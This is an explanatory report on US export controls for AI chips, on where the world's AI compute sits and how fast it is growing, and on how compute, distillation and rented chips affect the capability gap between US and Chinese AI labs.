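# How fast should US AI chips spread to data centres around the world?

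## What are AI chips, and how can the United States decide where they go?

An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running artificial intelligence models. Companies buy these chips by the thousand, mount them in servers and link the servers in data centres. The resulting computing power, usually called compute, largely determines how capable a model a company can train and how many people it can serve. US companies design most of the AI chips in use. The US government uses export law to decide which countries and companies may receive them, and since 2022 it has changed its policy several times on how freely they should spread.

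### What the chips do

A model is in practice a very long list of numbers called parameters. To run one, a chip converts the input into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer of the model, until the last layer produces a fragment of text or a piece of an image. This is called inference. Training uses far more of the same arithmetic. The model produces an answer to an example, and the training software measures how wrong the answer was, works out which way each parameter should move to make it less wrong, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this billions of times with new examples. Nearly all the work in both inference and training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third. An AI chip differs from the main processor in a laptop mostly in how many of these operations it performs at once.

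The usual reference point is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the Californian company Nvidia. Nvidia lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory and a power draw of up to 700 watts, and markets it for both training and inference. A single H100 is of little use for a large model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that is small by 2026 standards, has 175 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter it fills 350 gigabytes, so it takes five H100s just to hold it. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. One H100 running continuously at its theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers would need about ten years for that, and real chips fall well short of their peak. Ten thousand H100s could finish in about a day.

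Training a model on many chips only works if they can exchange results fast enough. Each chip handles a slice of the model or the data, and all of them have to keep swapping intermediate results, so a slow connection anywhere leaves the other chips idle. Nvidia connects the H100s within a server, typically eight of them, at 900 gigabytes per second, and links the servers with a dedicated high-speed network. This is why companies prefer to put training compute in a few very large sites. Inference depends less on fast connections between large numbers of chips. One copy of a finished model needs only a handful of chips, or a few servers for the biggest models, so an operator can run copies in many places.

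The sites have become very large. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), a guide to the data that the research group Epoch AI collects, puts about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, at the start of 2026.

### Why US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Few of the companies that design AI chips make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's H100 using a process that Nvidia (2024) says is tailored to its needs. Google designs the overall architecture of its AI chip, the TPU, while another US company, Broadcom, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. An AI chip can therefore be made in Taiwan, put into a server elsewhere in Asia and sent to a data centre in the Gulf without ever entering the United States.

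US export law generally covers advanced AI chips even when they are made abroad. The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods in the United States, goods of US origin and, under the foreign direct product rule, certain foreign-made goods. Roughly, the rule covers a foreign-made item if its maker produced it directly with specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Advanced AI chips tend to meet both conditions, since engineers design them with US software and factories make them with US tools. The regulations also cover re-exports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country, so the legal obligations continue after a chip's first sale.

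Foreign companies can be penalised for breaking the foreign direct product rule. In June 2026 the German engineering company Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million for shipping some $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) page. The goods weren't AI chips and Bosch had produced them outside the United States, but the rule still applied. The rule can also cut off a rival chip designer from its manufacturer. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, relied on TSMC for the main processing dies inside them until the United States tightened its controls, as You and colleagues note.

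### What a licence requirement attaches to

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, reviews licence applications with other departments, and investigates violations. It also keeps the Commerce Control List, a list of items under its licensing authority, with a code for each kind. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and servers that contain them fall mostly under 4A090.

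Whether an exporter needs a licence for an item on the list depends on what the item is, the destination, the end user (who will have it) and the end use (what they will do with it). An exporter can send an H100 to a German company's data centre in Germany without a licence, but needs one to send the same chip to Vietnam, because of the destination. If the data centre in Germany belongs to a subsidiary of a Chinese company, the exporter needs a licence because of the end user, even though Germany is a close US partner. Some requirements depend on the end use, whoever the owner is. For example, BIS has long restricted chips for use in Chinese supercomputers, and in November 2026 it added a requirement for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other restricted countries.

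These triggers differ in how easily an exporter can detect them. The destination is on the shipping papers, but the exporter may have to investigate to find out a customer's ultimate parent company or what a data centre's tenants do with it. The end-user and end-use rules for AI chips therefore apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the problem, which in export law includes having good reason to suspect it. BIS publishes lists of red flags that exporters are supposed to look into before they ship.

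For destinations, BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. The ones that matter most for AI chips, with the licensing policy that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) set out in its rule of October 2023, are these:

| Country group | Why a country is in it | Does an AI chip need a licence to go there? |
|---|---|---|
| D:5 | US arms embargo (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others) | Yes, with a presumption that BIS will refuse |
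| D:1 and D:4 | Concerns about national security (D:1) or missile technology (D:4) | Yes, since November 2023, with a presumption that BIS will approve unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau |
| A:5 | Close partners of the United States | Not because of the destination, with an exception for the United Arab Emirates |

Macau isn't formally in D:5 but gets the same treatment. A country can be in several groups at once. China, for example, is in D:1, D:4 and D:5. A country in D:1 or D:4 is exempt from that group's requirement if it is also in A:5 or in A:6, a second group of partners.

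The presumptions in the right-hand column strongly affect how restrictive a licence requirement is. With a presumption of approval, the requirement works more like a checkpoint than a ban, letting BIS review each deal, attach conditions or hold up the application. BIS can also change the presumption while keeping the requirement, as it did for China in January 2026, when it began to consider some chips case by case.

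The groupings also change. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the United States lifted its arms embargo on the country. In July BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from D:4 to A:5, but limited licence-free AI chips there to the government and approved companies. Many countries were in none of the groups that triggered a licence, and several of them became popular places to build data centres. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, BIS extended the licence requirement in November 2026 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for certain US-related recipients.

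The United States has controlled exports of AI chips only since October 2022, when BIS put them on the control list and required a licence to send them to China or Macau. A year later, BIS added chips that were nearly as useful for training and widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). It also extended the requirement to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operate, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

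### How to measure a chip, in law and in statistics

BIS needs a way to tell which chips are powerful enough to control, and it can't simply list product names, because manufacturers would rename or slightly alter the product. It uses a number called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The bit length is how many bits the chip uses for each number it multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, often about twice as fast when the length halves, so multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer's choice of format from changing the TPP much. A multiply-and-add counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' data sheets. If a chip supports several formats, the format with the highest TPP counts.

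For the H100 the sum has one trap in it. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the main version of the chip, but this assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the multiplications when a model's parameters contain zeros in a suitable pattern. A footnote on another copy of the data sheet from Nvidia gives the correction: without sparsity, halve the number. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants the figure without it. So:

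3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations per second

1,979 × 8 bits = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since the speed is half and the length double. The main threshold for control is 4,800 TPP, so an H100 is more than three times over it. (Chips with a lower TPP can still fall under the controls if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre. BIS added this test in 2023 so that buyers couldn't get around the rule with a larger number of small chips.)

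TPP also adds up across chips, so BIS can write rules about whole data centres. The November 2026 rule on renting out compute has a threshold of 12 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP per chip, that is about 758 H100s, or some 95 servers of eight chips each. Using Nvidia's advertised figure without halving it would give half as many chips.

People who count the world's compute, rather than regulate it, mostly use a simpler unit, the H100-equivalent, which is a chip's processing speed divided by that of an H100. You and colleagues estimate that one and a half Trainium2 chips make one H100-equivalent, so the million chips in Indiana come to around 670,000. Huawei's 910C, the main Chinese AI chip of 2025, is equivalent to roughly 0.8 of an H100. Researchers can use this unit to add Google's, Nvidia's and Huawei's chips into a single total. These totals are less certain than they look, because most companies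 don't publish how many chips they sell and Epoch has to infer the numbers from revenue, prices and satellite pictures of data centres.

Both measures also count arithmetic but not memory, which is often what limits a chip when it runs large models. For example, the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 that Nvidia promotes for running language models, has a TPP about 16 per cent lower than the standard H100. But it has more memory (94 gigabytes against 80) and can read from it faster, so it will be the better chip for some inference work. Neither measure reflects how well the chips are linked. Seven hundred and fifty H100s have the same scores whether they are in one well-connected cluster or scattered over fifty offices, though only the cluster would be much good for training a large model.

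### Three ways for a country to "have" compute

If an American cloud company builds a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents most of them to a start-up in Indonesia, which country has the compute?

- **Malaysia has it on its soil.** Its government can tax the site, inspect it, regulate it and, if relations really broke down, cut off the power or seize the building.
- **The United States has it through ownership.** The American company decides who may rent the chips and at what price, and it answers to US law.
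- **Indonesia has the use of it.** The start-up's engineers train and run their models there, from another country, for as long as the contract lasts.

National statistics on compute can refer to any of these, and a country may score high on one and near zero on another. Even within one country, the company that builds a data centre may not be the main user of its chips. Amazon built the Indiana campus for its own chips, but the main user of Trainium2 is another company, the AI developer Anthropic.

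Export controls have treated location, ownership and use differently. The licence requirements for destinations cover chips on a country's soil, and those for companies headquartered in restricted countries deal mostly with ownership. For a long time, the controls left a gap around use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't an export, since the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could, in many cases, rent one in a neighbouring country over the internet. BIS set out to restrict this kind of access, called remote access, in November 2026.

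## Where are the world's AI chips, and how fast is the number growing?

No government or company publishes a full count of AI chips by country. Researchers estimate the numbers from customs records, company accounts and lists of known data centres. Their results depend partly on which sources they use, but the broad picture is fairly clear. Close to three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, perhaps a tenth is in China, and the rest is in other countries. The total is growing so fast that chip companies sold most of it within the past year.

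### Following chips through customs

The best current estimate by location comes from a database of AI chip imports that Epoch AI made public in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world.

The method relies on a bottleneck in manufacturing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. (Packaging joins the finished processor to its memory and connections.) Researchers can therefore use trade records to work out where most of the world's supply goes from there. For the chips that China makes for its own use, they use production data.

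Taiwan's export records don't show where many chips end up, because the chips first go to a factory, often in a third place, that builds them into servers. S&P Global (2026) found that Mexico's imports from Taiwan rose by 146% in the year to June 2026, but that 93.9% of Mexico's exports of computer servers went to the United States. Relying on Taiwan's export records alone would therefore overstate how many AI chips stay in Mexico. Customs categories also generally don't separate AI chips from other electronics, so researchers have to infer some of the numbers from prices and trade patterns. Smugglers' false paperwork adds further error, mostly to the figure for China.

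The US share of new compute appears to be rising. 何 puts it at 78% for the first half of 2026. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, uses the same database and gives 60 to 63% for each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% for 2025, then the same 78%. The yearly figures come from these press accounts because Epoch's own summary gives only the average since 2022, but they are consistent with that average. The average is close to the recent figures because recent sales are much larger than those of 2022 or 2023.

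Compute outside the United States has been growing quickly, though more slowly than compute inside it. If the US share of new compute rose from 72% in 2025 to 78% in early 2026, the share of all other countries fell from 28% to 22%. But worldwide sales roughly doubled between the middle of those two periods, so 22% of the later total is over 50% more compute than 28% of the earlier one.

China received about 18% of the world's AI chips, but those chips supply only about 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China has about half the processing speed of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls. Figures for other countries are harder to find. The Indian news outlet ABP Live puts India at 1.6% of world compute but gives no clear source. If that is about right, India, the world's most populous country, has less than a tenth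 of the compute outside the United States and China.

### Owners, users and invoices

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This is close to the US share by location, 72%, but only by coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia adds to the hyperscalers' share but not to the US share by location. SpaceX's large site in Tennessee adds only to the US share, because SpaceX isn't one of the five.

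The ownership estimate divides total chip sales among buyers, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. It doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups Chinese companies into a single category, which counts the chips its researchers infer went to firms based in China and excludes smuggled ones. The hyperscalers' share is still useful for export policy because these five companies, all directly subject to US law, own most of the world's AI compute, including any they have installed abroad.

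Most of the companies developing the most advanced models don't own the chips they train and run them on (Epoch AI, *Data on AI Chip Owners*, 2026). In September 2026, Epoch AI added a third database, which estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, whoever owns the hardware (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

The distinction between location and use matters most for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can access about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, counting chips they bought legally, smuggled in or made at home, as well as compute available to them in other countries. A separate estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models would need, gave almost the same answer. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve much guesswork, and ChinaTalk claims accuracy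 only to within an order of magnitude. The biggest unknowns are smuggling and remote access, which policymakers would most like to know about.

Company accounts can be even more misleading about location. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia attributed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore, its second-largest share for any country. But Nvidia sorted these sales by the customer's billing address, and multinational companies often buy through a Singapore office for data centres elsewhere. The Singaporean government told parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to the country made up only about 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Ordinary invoicing can explain the gap, so it isn't in itself evidence of smuggling, but it does mean that billing data can't show where the chips went.

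### Known clusters and misleading rankings

Before the customs work, estimates of national shares usually relied on a list of large AI clusters that researchers compiled site by site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used the list to estimate that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%, with Britain, Germany and Japan far behind. World compute has more than doubled since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

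The Federal Reserve (2026) used the cluster list's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because they include only systems that researchers could verify and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The list still gives China a larger share than the customs data do, possibly because it also leaves out many ordinary data centres in the United States and elsewhere. If it missed a larger fraction of those than of China's clusters, it would overstate China's share. I expect the customs-based figure to be more accurate, because it starts from nearly the whole supply of chips rather than from the sites that researchers found.

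Some widely repeated rankings based on the same list are badly wrong. Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?* describes the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as having few but exceptionally powerful clusters. It credits ten countries with 496 large clusters and computing power equal to 79 million H100s, 39.7 million of them in the United States. The 79 million total can't describe chips that exist. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues' *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* cites an Epoch figure of about 20 million AI chips in the world's data centres in 2026. Even if all of them were TPUv7s, a recent Google chip that counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, they would equal only 46 million H100s.

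The likely explanation is that the ranking adds planned sites to operating ones. Epoch AI's cluster list includes both, labelled as such. One campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030, is listed at 20 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch describes as a very rough estimate from the site's stated power capacity. A rumoured Meta campus in the United States, which Epoch rates as unlikely, accounts for another 20 million. The Meta campus and two other planned US sites, in Louisiana and Texas, total 30 million, so the ranking probably could not reach 39.7 million without entries like these.

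Adding up the rows also causes double counting, because the list has a separate entry of 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Stargate UAE, which is part of the same Abu Dhabi campus. Mixing planned and operating sites distorts the comparison between countries, since some announce far more than others. The Federal Reserve showed planned clusters in a separate chart and left China out of it because there was too little information on Chinese plans. A ranking that includes announced projects will therefore tend to move the Gulf states up and China down.

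Counts of data centres are also a misleading guide to where AI chips are, because a site with a few racks of ordinary servers counts the same as one with several hundred thousand AI chips. La Nación's *Estados Unidos concentra la mayor cantidad de centros de datos* reports figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 that put Germany ahead of China: 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China.

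### How fast the total is growing

Growth estimates come from sales data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers deliveries by the five largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). Most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. Growth rates should be somewhat more reliable than the totals, because an error that inflates every year's total by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate.

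The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth has shown signs of slowing further since 2024, but Epoch AI doesn't find them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. An older estimate, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, put growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it measures total capacity rather than quarterly sales and includes the surge of 2023.

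The nine-month doubling is for compute. The number of chips grows more slowly because each generation is more powerful than the last. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their compute doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Satariano and colleagues apply the nine-month doubling to the number of chips and estimate that there will be 200 million by the end of 2028. If chips keep improving, the world could reach the amount of compute implied by that doubling with considerably fewer chips.

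Capacity for running AI agents has grown faster still. *AI chips* reports that it rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6-fold for compute. The figures differ because an H100-equivalent counts only processing speed, whereas the newer index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when an agent has a very long text in memory and adds a little to it at each step. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news article, explains that such work depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. By this index, one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight older H200s, an improved version of the H100. These figures are calculated, and in a check with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 managed only about half the predicted output. Still, a country that gets only older chips is probably further behind in running agents than its H100-equivalents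 suggest.

### What a year's refusal costs

With a growth rate, it is possible to estimate what a country loses when the United States refuses it chips for a while. Suppose that sales grow steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year and that nobody retires any chips. Total compute then also grows 2.5-fold a year, so the stock a year ago was 1/2.5, or 40%, of today's. The last year's sales make up the rest:

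1 − 1/2.5 = 60% of all compute ever sold

The real figures are close to this. Total compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so about 62% of it would have been added in that year.

A country that normally buys 5% of each year's sales, and so holds 5% of the stock, would be a big importer, with more than a quarter of all the compute outside the United States and China. If it gets nothing for a year, its share of the world's stock falls to 2.0%, because it still has 5% of the older 40% but none of the new 60%. Once it can buy 5% of sales again, the missed year matters less and less, because later sales are much larger. Chips sold worldwide in the missed year fall from 60% of the stock to 24% (60% ÷ 2.5) after one more year, and to 9.6% after two.

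| Time since the refusal ended | Share of the world's stock | Compute compared with no refusal | How far behind its normal path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 40% | 12 months |
| One year | 3.8% | 76% | Under 4 months |
| Two years | 4.5% | 90% | About 6 weeks |

A short refusal therefore hurts the country at the time, but the effect mostly wears off within two years. If the refusal continued, the country's share would fall to 2.0% after one year, 0.8% after two and 0.3% after three.

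The country could also catch up faster by buying the chips it missed. The next year's sales are 2.5 times as large, so the missed chips equal only 2% of them, and the country would need to buy 7% of the chips sold that year instead of 5%. It may not be able to, because demand for AI chips has continued to exceed supply.

If the build-out slows, a year's refusal does less immediate damage but takes longer to make up. At the sixfold growth of 2023, the country's share would drop to 0.8% but recover to 4.3% within a year. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the share would fall only to 3.3% but take two years to recover to 4.3%.

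The calculation leaves out the quality of the missed chips. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so about 78% of it came from that year's sales. A country that missed the whole year would have had 1.1% of this capacity instead of 5%. That year was probably unusual because it included the switch to Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips, and the next improvement looks smaller.

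Accounting for retired chips would change the result only a little, because most chips are too new to have worn out and the old ones make up a small part of the total.

Construction matters more, because the sales data count chips at delivery, and installing them and connecting the power can take months. A year without licences may set a country back much less than the table suggests if its data centres aren't ready, but if they are, expensive buildings stand empty while they wait for chips.

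The most doubtful assumption is that the country goes straight back to 5% of sales. A cloud company that can't get chips into one country may build in another, sign long contracts for electricity there and never return. A one-year refusal could then cause a permanent loss. But buyers who see a refusal coming can order early, and companies in the country can rent compute abroad while they wait.

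## What does a country gain in AI capability by hosting more chips?

A country can gain from hosting AI chips in three ways. Local companies can train leading models on them, local businesses and the government can run existing models on them, and foreign customers can pay to rent them. Training a leading model takes more compute than almost any country outside the United States and China has. Running models takes far less, so most hosts probably gain this way. Renting out chips brings in money but does not in itself add AI capability.

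### How much compute a leading developer uses

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Epoch took the power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed for its data centres, 1.9 gigawatts, and converted it into compute using the specifications of the Nvidia chips that OpenAI was probably renting. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending for 2025, $16 billion, by plausible rental prices gives a similar number.

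The figures for other developers are rougher. Anthropic probably had over a million H100-equivalents, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, probably had 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta own more, but they split their compute between their AI labs and other work, such as choosing which posts and adverts to show people. The five developers together probably had less than half of the world's operating AI compute.

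Even a big importer would find it hard to match one of these companies. The country in the last section's example, with 5% of the world's stock, would have had about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it had given every chip to a single developer, that developer would have had about 60% of what OpenAI had. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that capability depends on how much compute one project can concentrate, and that this is why a fivefold American advantage over China gives a lead of only a few months. Both countries split their chips among many companies. A smaller country could therefore partly make up for having fewer chips by concentrating them in one project, though its other users would then have to go without.

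The developer also doesn't need to be in the country that hosts the chips. The White House has asserted that Moonshot, a company based in Beijing, trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. K3, released in July 2026, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

### How far compute predicts capability

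Comparing the United States and China is the best way to test this, because both have strong developers but very unequal compute. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published the most thorough attempt in October 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, IFP estimated that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026) adds that IFP measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

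Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so it is easiest to think in doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each one worth 13 ÷ 4, or about three and a quarter months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

With this formula, twice the compute gives a lead of about three months, ten times gives 11 months and a hundred times gives 22. The formula simplifies IFP's analysis and will be least reliable far from the 16-fold case, but it shows why each extra chip adds less to a lead than the one before. A developer that goes from 1% to 2% of the leader's compute gains as many months as one that goes from 50% to 100%, and needs far fewer chips, though it is still very far behind.

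Three months per doubling is shorter than the six months OpenAI's compute takes to double at its growth rate of about fourfold a year, probably because better algorithms and data also get more out of each chip. A 16-fold gain in 13 months is about 13-fold a year. If compute accounts for a factor of four, better methods account for a factor of about three. On this explanation, the 13-month figure applies only to a follower that knows the same methods as the leader, as Chinese labs mostly do. A country with plenty of chips but few experienced researchers would be further behind than its compute suggests.

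The actual gap is much smaller than 13 months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Something other than compute must be helping the Chinese labs, and IFP's main candidate is distillation.

### Training on a rival's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, notes that companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI has sold tools for customers to do this. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model without permission.

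Distillation saves compute by skipping the trial and error in training. The leading American developers have little left to gain from training on internet text, so they use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Most attempts fail, and every attempt uses compute. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American firms now use more than half of their compute for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A competitor that collects the finished answers gets much of the benefit without using compute on the failures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

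IFP estimated that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months. That is two doublings, so the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving the Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The evidence for the 6.5-month figure is thin. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones. In one, training on 800,000 examples raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a small model with a low score has a lot of room to improve, and DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning. A lab that is already near the frontier, and sees only what a competitor chooses to show, may gain much less from distillation.

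The estimates also leave no room for any advantage of coming second other than distillation. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation from the 13-month lag expected from compute alone gives almost exactly the gap that Epoch observed. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists other ways to catch up besides training on a stronger model's outputs, including copying published innovations and inventing more efficient methods. ChinaTalk adds that labs can wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less. If these also help, then either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or compute alone would put China more than 13 months behind. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than IFP's figure.

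Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It points out that the original distillation technique needs information about a model's internal predictions that commercial services don't expose, and that every lab now routinely uses model-written training data. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible.

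IFP's figures have also changed. In August 2026, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* put the US compute advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that countering distillation could add seven more. That would make the lead about 15 months with a tenfold advantage, whereas the October analysis implies about 11. The general finding, that compute matters a great deal but followers recover much of the difference, is more reliable than any of the exact numbers.

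More chips probably make distillation work better too. IFP argues that a model much smaller than its teacher can learn less from it, so a lab without the compute to train and run a large model also gains less from distilling one.

A better test may be under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. In November 2026 the United States restricted the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the Chinese developer Zhipu is behind schedule with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Both claims rely on anonymous sources. Zhipu's delay became public only a week after the rule took effect,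 so the rule can hardly be the whole cause. The defences and the rule came at nearly the same time, so their effects will be hard to separate.

### Three months or thirteen?

Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. (Closed models are those whose developers keep the parameters to themselves.) The UK's AI Security Institute, as described in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in July. These estimates measure different things:

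| Estimate | Months behind | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2026 | 13 | A hypothetical: Chinese labs with a sixteenth of the compute and no distillation |
| Epoch AI | 7 on average | The best US and Chinese models by public release date, since 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | 4 to 7 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed models |
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | The best Chinese open-weight model and the best public closed models, on one day |

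The 13-month gap is an estimate of how far behind Chinese labs would be if they had to rely on their own compute alone, whereas Raschka's three months includes their gains from distillation, rented chips and published research. His figure also applies only to one point in time, because the gap shrinks whenever a Chinese lab releases a model and grows with the next American one.

Raschka used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65. A gap of 18 points can still mean a lag of only three months if the top scores are rising fast. Comparing public models also understates the American lead, because US companies often hold back their strongest models for months. ChinaTalk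 adds two months to the seven for this reason.

Raschka's figure is more useful for a third country that is deciding how many chips to seek and plans to run other people's models. It shows roughly how much a country gives up by downloading the best open model instead of subscribing to the best closed one. The 13-month figure is closer to what a country would face if it tried to train its own models with a sixteenth of the leaders' compute, and few countries have even that much.

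### Running models at home

Running one copy of a large model doesn't take many chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. They would just fit on 35 H100s, and five servers with eight H100s each would leave some memory for running the model. Almost any government could afford five such servers. But serving a national economy takes many copies running at once, and a shortage of chips matters most for this. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem much more than an individual training run. A country with few chips might manage one good training run and still be unable to run enough copies of the model for its hospitals, banks and software companies.

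The same chips also do more each year. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford University finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. But foreign cloud companies benefit from the same improvements, so a country without chips can often buy the same answers over the internet at a similar price. A host's advantage over that country is mostly control, since it can keep sensitive data at home and may be able to put its own users first in a shortage.

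That control matters most to militaries, intelligence services and those who defend a country's computer networks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months away. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British tests in which public models attacked a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and each attempt cost about £65. Defenders can use the same skills to find weaknesses before attackers do.

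Open models aren't far behind at this. On another simulated network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. Since a few dozen H100s are enough to run Kimi K3, a state can use it to attack others without hosting much compute. Large amounts of compute matter more for defence, which includes repeatedly checking all of a country's important software.

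### Rent from foreign customers

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, when it probably had about a million H100-equivalents on average, so each cost it around $16,000 that year. At that rate, a country that rented out 100,000 H100-equivalents would earn roughly $1.6 billion a year.

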